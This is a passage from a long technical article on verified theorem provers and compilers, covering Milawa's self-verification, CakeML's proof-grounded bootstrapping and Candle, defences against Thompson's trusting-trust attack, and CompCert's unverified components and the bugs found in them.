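| 8 | Records of rewriting steps | 171 | 1,430 |
| 9 | Rewriting without records | 129 | 440 |
| 10 | Rewriting with conditional rules, without records | 58 | 457 |
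| 11 | All remaining tactics | 27 | 163 |

The check took almost nine hours at level 2 and under three minutes at level 11. The gains are uneven because each level helps with only certain kinds of step, which a given proof may not contain.

Davis handled the most complicated code, the rewriter, in levels 8 to 10. He wrote a slow version that records every step it takes, and level 8 accepts those records as proofs. He then proved that a fast version, which keeps no records, always reaches the same result, so levels 9 and 10 could run the fast version instead. At level 11, one "proof step" can be a whole series of tactics, so the checker has become a theorem prover.

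To find these proofs, Davis first worked out a plan in ACL2, with about 2,700 definitions and 11,600 lemmas. He then repeated it almost lemma for lemma with Milawa's own level 11 tactics, which nobody had yet verified, and his software translated each result into a proof that the level below could check. Davis compares a prover that vouches for itself to a person answering the question "Do you ever lie?" He used Milawa to find the proof of its own faithfulness, but he did not trust the proof just because Milawa had found it.

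### The step that stays outside the proof

Once level 1 accepts the fidelity claim for level 2, the kernel starts running level 2 and adds whatever level 2 accepts to the list of theorems. Justifying this requires two assumptions.

Changing checkers assumes, among other things, that the fidelity claim is true, but the kernel has only a proof of it. Because of Löb's theorem, Milawa cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. The kernel changes checkers without such a proof, so anyone who relies on the result has to believe that the logic is sound.

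A consistent logic would not be enough to make the `switch` command safe. Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, but it proves that a proof of 0 = 1 exists, and therefore that every formula has a proof. If a kernel like Milawa's used this theory, a user could prove the fidelity claim for a checker that accepts everything. The user could then install that checker with `switch`, and the kernel would accept 0 = 1.

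The other assumption is that the Lisp program the kernel runs computes the same function as the definition in the logic, since the fidelity claim is only about the definition. Myreen and Davis, in *A verified runtime for a verified theorem prover*, quote John Harrison, who called this kind of step from logic to code a "glaring leap of faith". The step is small in Milawa because the kernel passes each definition it accepts to Lisp in the same form and does not let users redefine its own functions.

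In 2009 Davis supported both assumptions with written arguments and asked readers to inspect the kernel. The project's second phase replaced these arguments with proofs in HOL4.

### Proving the kernel and the runtime correct

Davis and Myreen defined a formula of Milawa's logic as true if it holds for every choice of values for its variables. They then proved in HOL4 that each of the 13 rules derives only true formulas from true formulas. The most interesting case was the induction rule, which uses an ordering much longer than the natural numbers. For this case, they relied on an existing HOL4 proof that no sequence can descend forever in this ordering.

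Definitions needed a separate argument, because each new one adds an axiom. Davis and Myreen proved that whenever a user has shown that a recursion stops, some function satisfies the definition. One complication came from functions such as this:

```
f(0, k) = k
f(n, k) = f(n − 1, 1 + f(n − 1, k))    if n > 0
```

The definition of f has one call to f inside another, so the condition for the recursion to stop mentions f before f is defined. Milawa checks the proof of this condition in an intermediate state, where formulas may contain the name f but proofs may not use its defining equation. The HOL4 model had to reproduce that state.

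Davis and Myreen used a tool to translate the kernel's 1,700 lines of Lisp into HOL4 functions and prove that the two versions agree. They then proved that every command preserves two facts: every formula on the list of theorems is provable by the original rules, and the current checker accepts only formulas provable by those rules.

The proof for `switch` justifies the step from provable to true, which could not be justified within Milawa. The user has proved the fidelity claim, and the HOL4 proof shows that provable formulas are true. The fidelity claim is therefore true, which means the new checker accepts only what the original rules can prove. This argument covers any checker that meets the kernel's conditions, so nobody had to repeat the proofs for levels 2 to 11 in HOL4.

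The remaining part was the runtime. Myreen had already verified a small Lisp system, but it was too slow and could not address enough memory, so he built a new one called Jitawa. It compiles functions while the program is running, because Milawa has to run checkers that do not exist when it starts. Jitawa consists of 8,200 lines of verified machine code for x86 processors, which most personal computers used at the time. A tool generated most of this code from functions in HOL4, along with proofs that the machine code computes those functions. An unverified C program of 200 lines, with some assembly code, sets aside memory and starts the verified part.

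The top-level theorem joins these results:

**If Jitawa starts with enough memory and reads Milawa's kernel followed by any input for it, then it either stops with an error message, or prints only acceptable lines followed by "SUCCESS". A line that announces a theorem is acceptable only if the theorem is true.**

The original kernel printed only the number and name of each theorem, so Davis and Myreen added a command that prints the formula. Functions in the logic have no access to Lisp's `print`, so a user-defined checker can't print a fake announcement.

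The theorem allows an error message at any time, because memory may run out. A runtime that always stopped immediately with an error would therefore satisfy it, much as a compiler that rejects every program satisfies CompCert's definition of a verified compiler. Davis and Myreen showed by experiment that Jitawa does not always fail in this way, by running it through all the bootstrapping proofs without an error.

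The work found no soundness bugs in Milawa, but it revealed two minor errors. A table of functions lacked an entry, and the kernel accepted definitions with malformed parameter lists. Both errors appeared in the main text of Davis's thesis, and several careful readers had missed them. Davis and Myreen saw no way to derive a false statement from either, though the second could probably have caused unpredictable behaviour on an ordinary Lisp system.

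### How large the proofs are, and how long they take

Published figures for Milawa differ, partly because they count different things. The 2,700 definitions and 11,600 lemmas in the thesis belong to the ACL2 plan. In 2015, Davis and Myreen counted 2,081 definitions and 13,563 theorems in the bootstrapping proofs. The total of 15,644 is consistent with the "over 15,000 proof files" they reported in 2011.

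These files total 8.4 gigabytes according to the 2015 paper, a rounded 8 according to the 2011 paper, and 9 according to the slides for Davis's thesis defence. Jitawa reads a different version, a single 4-gigabyte file that uses 525 million abbreviations to avoid repeating parts of proofs.

The time depends on the computer and the Lisp system. Davis's slides list runs of 13.8, 19.8 and 31.2 hours on three machines, all using Clozure Common Lisp, which is fast but unverified. In 2011, Clozure took 16 hours on another computer. Jitawa was about eight times slower, which is consistent with the five days reported in 2015. Using Clozure instead of Jitawa saves four days but gives up the guarantee about the runtime.

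Some code counts also vary. Earlier papers give 2,000 lines for the kernel, and the difference is probably the 300 lines it needs to run on Common Lisp. Jitawa had 7,500 lines of machine code in 2011, while *Towards verified theorem provers*, a 2014 talk, gives roughly 7,000 instructions. The 8,200 figure comes from the 2015 paper, which has the fullest account of the theorem. Milawa and Jitawa together took about four person-years.

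### What is still trusted

The theorem is about a model of an x86 processor, and the model covers only the instructions Jitawa needs. The model's 32-bit predecessor was tested extensively against real processors, but Davis and Myreen tested the 64-bit version less thoroughly. A real processor may also have a design fault or fail while running.

The C program has to set up memory correctly. Jitawa also calls standard C routines to read its input and print its output, and the proof assumes that these work. For example, it assumes that the reading routine returns the next part of the input and returns nothing only when the input has ended. The operating system has to keep other programs from changing Jitawa's memory.

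People also have to check the definitions in the theorem. If Davis and Myreen had made a mistake in defining when a Milawa formula is true, HOL4 would have accepted a correct proof of the wrong statement. They point out that a simple program for checking written-out proofs also depends on an operating system, a compiler or runtime, and hardware. There is now much stronger evidence that Milawa's kernel and runtime are correct than there usually is for such a program.

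Finally, a bug in HOL4 could lead Milawa to accept something false only by hiding a real error in Milawa, in Jitawa or in the reasoning about them. But Davis and Myreen ran HOL4 on an ordinary ML system, with the same kind of large, unverified runtime that Jitawa had replaced for Milawa.

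## CakeML: compiling a compiler inside the logic

Jitawa consists of verified machine code, but most people would rather write and verify programs in a high-level language and leave the machine code to a compiler, which then joins the trusted base. Verifying the compiler solves only part of this problem, because the proof is usually about the compiler's source code, while people run a binary that another compiler produced.

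### An attack that leaves no trace in the source

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed how this can go wrong in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Suppose an attacker can edit the source code of a C compiler written in C. The first edit makes the compiler recognise the program that checks login passwords and add a secret password to it. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this, so the attacker adds a second edit that makes the compiler insert both edits when it recognises its own source code. The attacker then compiles this version, installs the binary and restores the original source.

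The source code of both the compiler and the login program is now clean. But people compile each new version of the compiler with the old binary, which puts both edits back. According to thaliaarchi's personal notes page *Trusting Trust*, Thompson has confirmed that he carried out the attack internally. Somebody noticed it because a mistake made the binary one byte longer each time it compiled itself.

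A proof about a compiler's source code doesn't protect against a corrupted binary that miscompiles it. The theorem is still true of the source, but it doesn't describe the program that runs. An ordinary bug in the binary can cause the same problem without an attacker.

### From a function to machine code

CakeML is a programming language based on a large part of Standard ML, and its compiler is a function in HOL4's logic. *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems* (Myreen, 2021) traces the project to Myreen and Scott Owens's dissatisfaction, around 2012, with how people usually got runnable programs out of proof assistants. They defined a function in the logic, proved theorems about it, and had the proof assistant print it as source code in a language such as OCaml or Haskell. This last step, called extraction, came with no theorem that the code behaved like the function.

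CakeML has a tool called the translator, which takes a function in HOL4, writes a CakeML program for it, and proves that the two agree. For `reverse`, it would prove that the CakeML program, given a list, returns what `reverse` gives in the logic. Nobody has to trust the translator, because HOL4's kernel checks the proof for each function. Functions in the logic cannot read files or print, so the developers wrote a few lines of CakeML by hand to handle the compiler's input and output, and verified them separately.

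The next step is to compile the resulting program without a compiler binary. HOL4 can evaluate a function by applying the equations that define it. For example, from the definition of `reverse`, it can derive the theorem `reverse [True, False] = [False, True]`. In the same way, it can apply the compiler function to the compiler's own source code and derive a theorem whose right-hand side is a long list of bytes.

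Kumar calls the whole method proof-grounded bootstrapping. It combines three theorems, which look like this in simplified form:

Correctness for the CakeML compiler means that if it compiles any program P to machine code C, and P has no run-time errors, then C, once installed, behaves as P does, except that it may stop early for lack of memory.

2. Certificate     source has no run-time errors, and for any input s
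                     it prints compiler(s) and stops.

3. Bootstrapping   compile(source) = bytes

   In 1, let P be source and C be bytes. Both conditions hold,
   by 3 and 2. Therefore:

4. Result          For any input s, bytes, once installed,
                     print compiler(s) and stop,
                     but may stop early for lack of memory.
```

Here `compiler` is the complete compiler, with its parser and type checker, and `source` is the CakeML program that the translator made from it. The function `compile` is only the back end, which turns parsed programs into machine code. HOL4 can skip parsing and type checking in line 3 because `source` is already parsed and line 2 rules out run-time errors.

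The argument is not circular, because the proof of line 1 does not depend on having run the compiler. Line 1 is a theorem about all programs, and the compiler's own source code is one of them.

The method works for any verified program. If a verified sorting program is compiled this way, the final theorem is about the particular bytes of the compiled program and the definition of sorting. Neither the compiler nor the definition of the CakeML language appears in the theorem, so a mistake in either cannot make it false.

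In the first version of CakeML, from 2014, this method produced only an intermediate bytecode for most of the compiler. Kumar and colleagues verified the final step to x86-64 machine code separately, with much more manual work. *The Verified CakeML Compiler Backend* (Tan and colleagues, 2019) describes a newer compiler for which the method produces machine code.

Evaluating a function in HOL4 is slow because every step passes through the kernel. In a set of slides, Kumar contrasts this with Isabelle's faster method, which prints the function as an ordinary program, compiles and runs it, and reads the answer back. This method gives no proof, so Isabelle has to accept the answer as an axiom. Using it would put an ordinary compiler back in the trusted base, and Thompson's attack could then work again.

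### What remains in the trusted base

CakeML's method removes extraction from the trusted base, along with the compiler and runtime of the language that extraction targets. CompCert still relies on extraction to OCaml and on the OCaml compiler. CakeML's developers also verified its own runtime, including the garbage collector.

We still have to trust HOL4 and Poly/ML, the ordinary ML system that runs it. In principle, a corrupted Poly/ML could carry out Thompson's attack one level down, by recognising HOL4's kernel and making it accept a false version of line 3. But uncorrupted builds on different ML systems should produce the same bytes, so comparing the Poly/ML build with one from another system could expose the attack.

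The final theorem also depends on a model of the processor. Kumar distinguishes detailed models like this one from things that a proof simply assumes to work, and aims to leave only the models and the theorem prover in the trusted base. Kanabar (2023) connected the CakeML compiler's correctness theorem to a much more realistic specification of the Armv8 instruction set. Andreas Lööw designed a small processor called Silver in the hardware language Verilog and proved that the circuit description implements Silver's instruction set. For programs that run on Silver, the instruction-set model is therefore no longer an assumption, although people still have to trust the definition of Verilog and whatever turns the description into a physical chip.

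The phrase "once installed" in line 4 covers several things that nobody has verified. The bytes must be in the right place in memory, and certain registers must hold the right addresses. Unverified assembly code arranges this. C code handles input and output, and a linker joins everything into one executable file.

This also affects people who use the finished compiler. The compiler outputs a text file that contains the new program's bytes inside another copy of the assembly code. The bytes are correct by line 1, but no theorem covers the whole file. Tan and colleagues could have applied line 1 again to prove something about the compiled program as it runs, but they saw little to gain without a formal model of linking and loading.

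The exception for lack of memory is needed because CakeML's lists and numbers can outgrow any computer's memory. Myreen calls it an "irritating get-out clause", and Jitawa's theorem has a similar one. CakeML's developers have since created a way to prove how much memory a particular program needs, which can show that the program won't run out.

### Candle, a prover that compiles code as it runs

Candle is a version of HOL Light that runs on CakeML. According to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, Candle's developers have proved that every fact its machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic. The proof builds on Kumar and colleagues' self-formalisation of that logic.

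Users of HOL Light write their own ML functions to build proofs during a session, so Candle has to compile new code while it is running. The new functions must be able to call the old ones and exchange theorems with them. CakeML's first version could compile code interactively, but its developers gave this up when they redesigned the compiler to produce faster code. In *Cakes That Bake Cakes* (2023), Sewell, Myreen and colleagues restored this with an operation called `Eval`, which compiles a new program, writes the machine code into memory after the existing code, and runs it.

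The proof was the difficult part, because CakeML's compiler uses eight intermediate languages and every instruction needs a defined meaning in each. After the first few stages, `Eval` has become an instruction to run certain bytes, and its definition has to identify the program those bytes represent. Working backwards from the bytes would be impractical, so Sewell and colleagues added to the proof an imaginary list of all the programs that `Eval` will receive in future. In the proof, running some bytes means taking the next program from the list, checking that it compiles to exactly those bytes, and behaving as that program does. The real machine has no such list and never makes this check.

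`Eval` works only on Linux computers with x86-64 processors. Some processors have to clear cached instructions before they run new code, and the operating system has to permit the program to execute memory it has just written. CakeML's machine model includes neither requirement, so the code that handles them is unverified. The theorem also assumes that the program reads some data correctly from a file when it starts.

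Candle's theorem covers any code that a user enters, so the trick with OCaml strings that Harrison knew of in HOL Light can't produce a false theorem in Candle. But a user's code can print any text, including text that looks like a theorem, so the guarantee applies only to what the kernel sends through a special output channel. By default, this channel leads to the same place as all other output, so a user who wants to separate real theorems from imitations has to change a C function and rebuild the system.

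### The cost of building it

In 2019, translating the compiler into CakeML took about 9 hours, and evaluating it on its own source took another 24 to 30. In two older build logs, the evaluation used 84 and 96 gigabytes of memory. According to CakeML's current build instructions, the build takes several hours, and 64 gigabytes "might be a minimum". Many users will prefer to download a finished compiler, but then they have to trust whoever built it and the server that supplied it.

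The compiler stage that decides which values to keep in the processor's few registers was too slow to evaluate in HOL4. Tan and colleagues had an ordinary program make these choices and then checked in HOL4 that no two values needed at the same time shared a register. The program is an oracle, meaning that its answers need checking but its code does not. The resulting theorem has no additional assumptions.

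*Fast, Verified Computation for HOL ITPs* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gain from adding a fast method of calculation to Candle's kernel. HOL provers normally store numbers as binary digits and apply a separate rule to each digit, so even 5 + 9 takes many steps. The new method converts the whole expression into ordinary numbers and pairs, calculates the answer directly, and returns a single theorem.

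To justify this, Abrahamsson and colleagues proved that the ordinary rules can always derive the same theorem. As in Milawa, that longer derivation has to exist, but the kernel doesn't have to construct it. Because users can define "+" to mean something unusual, the kernel also requires theorems showing that the arithmetic symbols have their normal meanings.

They then copied the method into HOL4's kernel "with only minor changes". Evaluating the compiler for x86-64 now takes about 45 minutes instead of 14.5 hours. A full test for several processors takes less than a day, down from two and a half, even though it now covers one more processor.

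The speedup requires extra trust, because the proof is about Candle's kernel, not HOL4's. CakeML's trusted base now contains an unverified copy of verified code. The risk seems small because the changes were minor, and a shorter build also makes it easier for others to repeat the work and compare the bytes.

### Two other answers to Thompson

David A. Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler to check a suspect one. Suppose that A is the suspect binary, S is its supposed source code, and T is a different compiler for the same language:

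```
Compile S with T to get X.
Compile S with X to get Y.
Compare Y with A, byte by byte.
```

X and A will usually contain different machine code because different compilers produced them. But if A was faithfully compiled from S, both implement S, so they should produce the same output when they compile S. If A was originally produced by compiling S with itself, Y should be identical to A. A back door in A would make Y differ from A, unless T had a back door that put the same code into X.

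The method requires a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. T can be slow and have bugs, as long as it compiles S correctly. A match shows that the binary corresponds to its source code, but not that the source code is correct, because any bug in S will be in both A and Y.

The other approach starts from a binary so small that a person can check every byte. In 2023, the GNU Guix project announced a chain of builds that uses no large compiler binary of unknown origin. It begins with a 357-byte program that does little more than convert hexadecimal digits into binary. People use this program to build a slightly more capable tool, then an assembler, a simple C compiler, and eventually a modern version of GCC, a widely used C compiler.

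This shows where a compiler came from, but it doesn't prove anything about what the compiler does. Somebody still has to read the source code of every tool in the chain, and can miss an honest mistake. The 357-byte first program also needs a computer to run on, usually with a far larger operating system.

CakeML's theorem is stronger because it describes what the machine code does. The other two methods can still help check the parts it leaves unverified, such as the C compiler that CakeML needs or the ML system that runs HOL4.

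### New compilers, and proofs written by AI

Several recent projects reuse CakeML's proofs. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025), by Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, verifies two tools for Dafny, a language in which programmers write specifications next to their code. One is a compiler built on CakeML, and the other works out what has to be proved for the code to meet its specification. Brack, published in 2026, does the same kind of compilation for Scheme. The compiler for Pancake, a simpler language for low-level software, reuses the later stages of CakeML's compiler and many of their proofs, as *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) explains.

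No title in CakeML's list of publications, which extends into 2026, mentions proofs written by AI. However, Bernstein (2026) pointed to related work in which a language model translated proofs from mathematics textbooks into HOL Light. Candle accepts the same variety of OCaml as HOL Light, so its verified kernel may be able to recheck such proofs.

AI has also written proofs for other verified compilers. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (2026) describes Axon, which a coding agent wrote in Lean. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), Paraskevopoulou had Claude Opus 4.6 prove the correctness of one stage of CertiCoq, a compiler for programs written in Rocq. She guided the model but wrote none of the proof. Human experts had spent several months on the proof for a closely related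 stage, and the model used their proof as a template.

A proof written by an AI system can be used in a chain like CakeML's as well as a human one, provided that the checker is sound and the theorem is the right one. Each stage's theorem still has to fit the next. CertiCoq's developers have verified its individual components, but according to the Dafny paper they were still working on a single theorem for the whole compiler. CertiCoq also produces C code, which then has to be compiled by a C compiler such as CompCert.

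## CompCert: untrusted helpers and trusted edges

CompCert translates C, the language of most operating systems and embedded controllers, into assembly code. In March 2026 it passed qualification for a computer on ATR 42 and 72 airliners. According to CompCert's news page, this was the first time makers of critical avionics software could claim certification credit for their choice of compiler.

CompCert's developers wrote most of the compiler as functions in Rocq and proved them correct there. Unlike CakeML, CompCert depends on extraction and the OCaml compiler, and its developers wrote some of the OCaml code by hand. Two studies have examined the unproved parts closely enough to show which contain errors.

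### What the theorem promises

Leroy states the theorem in this form:

```
For all S, C and B:

  compile(S) = OK(C)  and  S ⇓ B  and  B ∉ Wrong   ⟹   C ⇓ B
```

S is the source program, C is the compiled program, and S ⇓ B means that S runs with behaviour B. In words, if the compiler accepts S, and S never does anything undefined, then C behaves as S does. A program's behaviour includes all input and output and whether the program ends, but not its running time or memory use.

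A user also wants to know that C does nothing else. The assembly language is deterministic, so C has only one behaviour for given inputs, and that behaviour must be B.

Wrong is the set of behaviours in which the program does something that the C standard leaves undefined, such as writing past the end of an array. The theorem guarantees nothing about such programs. Monniaux (2023), in *Memory Simulations, Security and Optimization in a Verified Compiler*, gives an example program that fills a ten-element array with as many copies of the address of a function, `quack`, as the user requests, and then prints "normal". If the user requests twelve, the extra copies overwrite the program's return address. The program then jumps to `quack`, which it was never supposed to call, and prints "quack".

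Attackers exploit real programs in the same way. CompCert's theorem still held when it compiled this program, because the source had no defined behaviour once it wrote past the array. Monniaux added a common defence to a fork of CompCert. The compiled program places a secret value next to the return address and stops if that value has changed. He proved that the defence preserves the behaviour of correct programs, but a programmer who wants the full guarantee must also show that the source does nothing undefined.

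### From a C file to an executable

In the theorem, S and C are both syntax trees, which represent a program's structure as data. A programmer starts with a text file and ends with an executable, so the steps from the text file to S and from C to the executable are unproved.

| Stage | What happens | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | An external program inserts shared files and expands abbreviations | Trusted |
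| Parsing | CompCert turns the text into a syntax tree | Mostly verified |
| Elaboration | OCaml code adds types and simplifies the tree | Trusted, though a verified type checker examines the result |
| Compilation proper | 15 passes turn the tree into an assembly syntax tree | Verified, with some results checked after the fact |
| Expansion | OCaml code replaces pseudo-instructions with real ones | Trusted |
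| Printing | OCaml code writes the instructions as text | Trusted |
| Assembling and linking | External programs produce the executable | Trusted, unless a separate tool checks the result |

CompCert's manual estimates that about 90% of the compiler's algorithms are verified. Some of the rest would be hard to verify because they have no mathematical specification. Leroy asks what meaning a program's text could have other than that of the tree the parser builds from it. CompCert's developers therefore proved that the parser follows a formal grammar of C. The parser still relies on an unverified "pre-parser" to work out which names stand for types. Without that information, `a * b;` could be either a multiplication or a declaration of `b` as a pointer.

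Each of the 15 passes has its own proof. The developers usually define when a state of the pass's input program matches a state of its output program. They then prove that whenever the input program takes a step, the output program can take steps with the same visible effects and reach a matching state. Since each pass preserves behaviour, so does the whole sequence.

The verified passes produce some pseudo-instructions that no processor has, such as "reserve space on the stack" or "copy this block of memory". Expanding them into real instructions is outside the proof, partly because of how CompCert models memory. In the model, memory consists of separate blocks, and a pointer is a block's name and a position inside it. A real processor has a single range of addresses and reserves stack space by subtracting from the stack pointer. The model cannot directly express that subtraction.

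For the last stage, the company AbsInt sells a tool called Valex, which compares the finished executable with CompCert's assembly code on some processors.

### An unverified program proposes, a verified one checks

Register allocation shows how a verified pass can use unverified code. The early passes let a program have any number of variables, but a processor has only a few registers, and anything that does not fit has to go into slower memory. Here is a small calculation before and after allocation to two registers:

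```
Before              After, with x and c in R1, and y, a and b in R2

a = x + y           R2 = R1 + R2
b = a * 2           R2 = R2 * 2
c = x - b           R1 = R1 - R2
return c            return R1
```

A variable is live while the program may still need its current value. Two variables that are live at the same time usually need different registers, and compiler writers say they interfere. Here x interferes with y, a and b, because the third line still needs x. Y, a and b can share a register, because each stops being live when the next becomes live.

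Choosing the registers amounts to colouring a graph. Each variable is a point, each interference is a line, and the two ends of a line must have different colours. Finding a good colouring is hard, and the best methods are difficult to prove correct. In the version that Leroy described in 2009, verified code worked out which variables interfere, and an unverified OCaml program proposed a colouring. A verified checker then tested three conditions:

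- Variables that interfere have different locations.
- No variable is in a register that the program will overwrite while the variable is live, as can happen in a function call.
- Whole numbers are in registers for whole numbers, and floating-point numbers are in registers for those.

Suppose a bug in the OCaml program put b in R1. The second line would overwrite x. With x = 10 and y = 1, the program would return 0 instead of −12. The checker would detect that b and x interfere but share a register, and compilation would stop with an error.

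The OCaml program is an oracle, like the one that chooses registers for CakeML, and a bug in it cannot make the compiler produce wrong code. The same idea works for a whole compiler:

```
safe-compile(S):
    if  compile(S) = OK(C)  and  validate(S, C) = true,  return OK(C)
    otherwise                                            return Error
```

If someone has proved that `validate` accepts only correct translations, `safe-compile` is a verified compiler, no matter who wrote `compile` or how many bugs it has. Checking each translation like this, instead of proving the compiler correct for all programs, is called translation validation. `validate` still has to be verified, but it can be much simpler than `compile`.

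The disadvantage of checking results after the fact is that a user may be left without a compiled program. Inria's *register allocation* compares this approach with a colouring program that Blazy, Robillard and Appel verified directly. Their program avoids the problem, but its proof took 4,800 lines. Rideau and Leroy, in *Validating Register Allocation and Spilling*, instead verified a checker for the entire allocation pass, including the moves between registers and memory. The checker works backwards through the code, inferring which variable each register or memory slot has to match. Since version 2.0 in 2013, CompCert has had a new register allocator whose results are checked after the fact.

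### A theorem that is false when the program runs

Rocq knows nothing about the OCaml code inside an oracle. The developers declare an axiom stating that a function of a certain type exists, and tell the extractor which OCaml function to use for it. Monniaux and Boulmé show what can go wrong with a function f that takes no real input and returns a number. In simplified form:

```
Axiom         f is a function that returns a number.
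Definition    z = (f() equals f())
Theorem       z = true

OCaml code supplied for f:  add 1 to a counter and return its value.
```

In Rocq, as in mathematics, a function always gives the same result for the same input, so z is true and the kernel correctly accepts the proof. But when the extracted program runs, the first call returns 1 and the second returns 2, so z is false. The kernel and the extractor both work correctly, but the axiom describes f as a mathematical function, and the OCaml code isn't one.

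CompCert's register allocator keeps some state between calls, so it might give different answers for the same input. This would cause harm only if CompCert called it twice on the same input and went wrong because the answers differed. Monniaux and Boulmé consider that unlikely but not obviously impossible.

One fork, CompCert-KVX, avoids the problem for some oracles by stating only that a call *may* return a certain value. A proof then cannot assume that two calls return the same value, so the theorem about z is no longer provable. Applying this throughout CompCert would require rewriting much of it, because all code that calls such a function must be written in the same style.

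A badly written axiom can do more damage. Suppose a developer wants to declare a natural number smaller than 10 but types "smaller than 0". No such number exists, so the axiom is a contradiction, and Rocq will accept a proof of anything. Developers can guard against this by first proving that a suitable constant exists. CompCert's developers also avoid axioms about how OCaml functions behave.

The extractor removes the proofs from a Rocq definition and prints the rest as OCaml. Rocq allows some programs that OCaml's type checker would reject, such as a function that returns a number for some inputs and a truth value for others. For these programs, the extractor inserts `Obj.magic`, which makes the type checker accept a value as any type. An error in the extractor could therefore produce code that misinterprets its own data, which OCaml's types normally prevent.

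Monniaux and Boulmé doubt that this has happened unnoticed. The extractor applies the same general rules everywhere, so they think a mistake is unlikely to get through the tests and cause only subtle errors. They also point out that CompCert may be the only major project that relies on the extractor, so other users have not tested it much.

### Six CPU-years of random programs

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers with random programs. Their generator, Csmith, writes C programs that each end by printing a number calculated from the program's variables. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the numbers printed. If one compiler's version printed a different number from the others, that compiler probably had a bug.

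This works only if the program has a single correct result. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 cases where the compiler may choose among several behaviours. Csmith avoids them by analysing each piece of code before adding it to the program and by inserting run-time checks. The method would miss an error that all the compilers shared, but Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result.

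In three years, they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced wrong code.

CompCert was one of the 11. Its first wrong result came from this function:

```
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression `1 && x` is 0 or 1, and −1 is less than either, so the function should return 1. The code CompCert generated returned 0, which is the answer if the comparison treats −1 as a very large unsigned number. Yang and colleagues found six bugs of this kind, all in the unverified front end.

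Two others were at the opposite end of the compiler. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44432, which does not fit in the 16 bits the PowerPC processor allows for it. CompCert's model of the processor omitted that limit. The assembler rejected the instruction, so no wrong program resulted.

Yang and colleagues found errors in the optimisations of every compiler they tested except CompCert. After about six CPU-years of testing, CompCert's development version of early 2011 was also the only compiler in which Csmith had revealed no wrong-code errors. This is strong evidence that the verified passes are correct for the kinds of programs Csmith generated, which did not include floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or dynamic memory allocation.

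CompCert's main developer responded by extending the verified part to cover C's implicit conversions between number types, where the front-end bugs had been. A verified parser followed in 2014 and a verified type checker in 2015. In 2021 the developers also moved bit fields, which pack several small values into one word of memory, into the verified part.

### Errors at the machine end

Monniaux and Boulmé reviewed the errors found in CompCert and its forks up to 2022. None was in the verified parts, and none came from extraction or from axioms about OCaml code. Two were in the rules for elaboration. In one, a program declared an array of four characters with the same name as an earlier array of three, and used the new array's size on the same line. CompCert gave the size of the old array.

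Most of the bugs were in the code that expands and prints instructions. For some instructions that multiply two numbers and add a third, CompCert printed the numbers in the wrong order. CompCert-KVX printed "nand" as "and", which gives the opposite result. Both errors went unnoticed in ordinary use because the instructions were rare. A more serious bug affected the code for copying memory on four processor architectures. That code checked incorrectly whether two registers were the same, so CompCert could produce a wrong program without any warning.

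The models of the processors had errors too. A pseudo-instruction often needs spare registers, and CompCert's model has to list the ones that the instruction overwrites. These lists were incomplete on three architectures. The errors apparently never led to wrong code, because CompCert did not keep lasting data in the unlisted registers. But if a developer had added an optimisation that did, the compiler would have produced wrong programs, even if the optimisation's proof was complete and correct.

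CompCert-KVX had another error of this kind. Its target processor has a load instruction that returns 0 when the address is invalid, and the model included this rule. But the model treated an address just past the end of an array as invalid, while the processor checks only whole pages of memory. The real instruction could therefore return whatever was stored there. The developers corrected the model to treat the value as unknown.

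Monniaux and Boulmé attribute most of the bugs to tedious code with many cases, too few systematic tests, and the need to keep the model and the expansion code consistent by hand. They recommend testing more and moving the choice between cases into verified code. *Testing a Formally Verified Compiler* (2023) describes how developers of CompCert extensions now combine tests with proofs.

Later releases fixed more errors in the same places. The May 2024 release notes, under the heading *ISO C conformance*, listed fixes for a wrong instruction for reserving stack space on Windows and an error in printing the name of an ARM register. In February 2026, *github AbsInt/CompCert v3.17* listed corrections to the elaboration of `switch` statements and to the instructions for some memory accesses.

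*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes a fork of CompCert that moves part of this trusted code into the proof. The fork compiles C code for a system that shuts down nuclear reactors when necessary. That code copies a lot of data between structures, and the original CompCert expanded these copies with unverified OCaml code. In the fork, an oracle proposes ways to merge neighbouring copies, and a verified checker accepts or rejects them. Another verified pass splits each copy into pieces small enough for the processor to move in one step each. The trusted code only has to translate each piece by a fixed rule.

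The functions that route input signals ran 1.64 times as fast on average, and 1.9 times as fast with the variables reordered. Berard and Kreckel could not remove the last translation from the trusted base, because CompCert's memory model does not represent parts of a pointer as ordinary bytes. They have not yet added the improvements to the production toolchain.

### Which unproved parts to work on first

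Monniaux and Boulmé see a "chasm" between what interests experts in proof assistants and what would make verified compilers more reliable. Academics focus heavily on eliminating extraction and axioms, where the review found no bugs. Monniaux and Boulmé would first compare CompCert's model of instructions and calling conventions with real machines. Similarly, in 2009 Leroy was least worried about Rocq itself and thought the formal definitions of C and assembly might be the most delicate part. The lead designer of seL4 is concerned that CompCert's model of C may differ from the one in seL4's proofs.

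The reason to replace extraction is that it leaves a lot of unverified code between a proof and the program that runs. Œuf (Mullen, Pernsteiner and colleagues, 2018) is a verified compiler for part of Rocq's programming language. An unverified program first turns a Rocq function into a syntax tree. Another function converts the tree back, and Rocq checks that the result equals the original, so nobody has to trust the first program. Œuf then translates the tree into one of CompCert's intermediate languages, and CompCert completes the compilation.

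Œuf also precisely defines how C code may call the compiled function. A C program has to handle input and output for the Rocq function, and with ordinary extraction people have to trust the connection between the two. With Œuf they can prove that connection correct, so Œuf addresses both extraction and one of the practical boundaries that Monniaux and Boulmé worry about. Mullen and colleagues used Œuf to build a program that calculates SHA-256 checksums.

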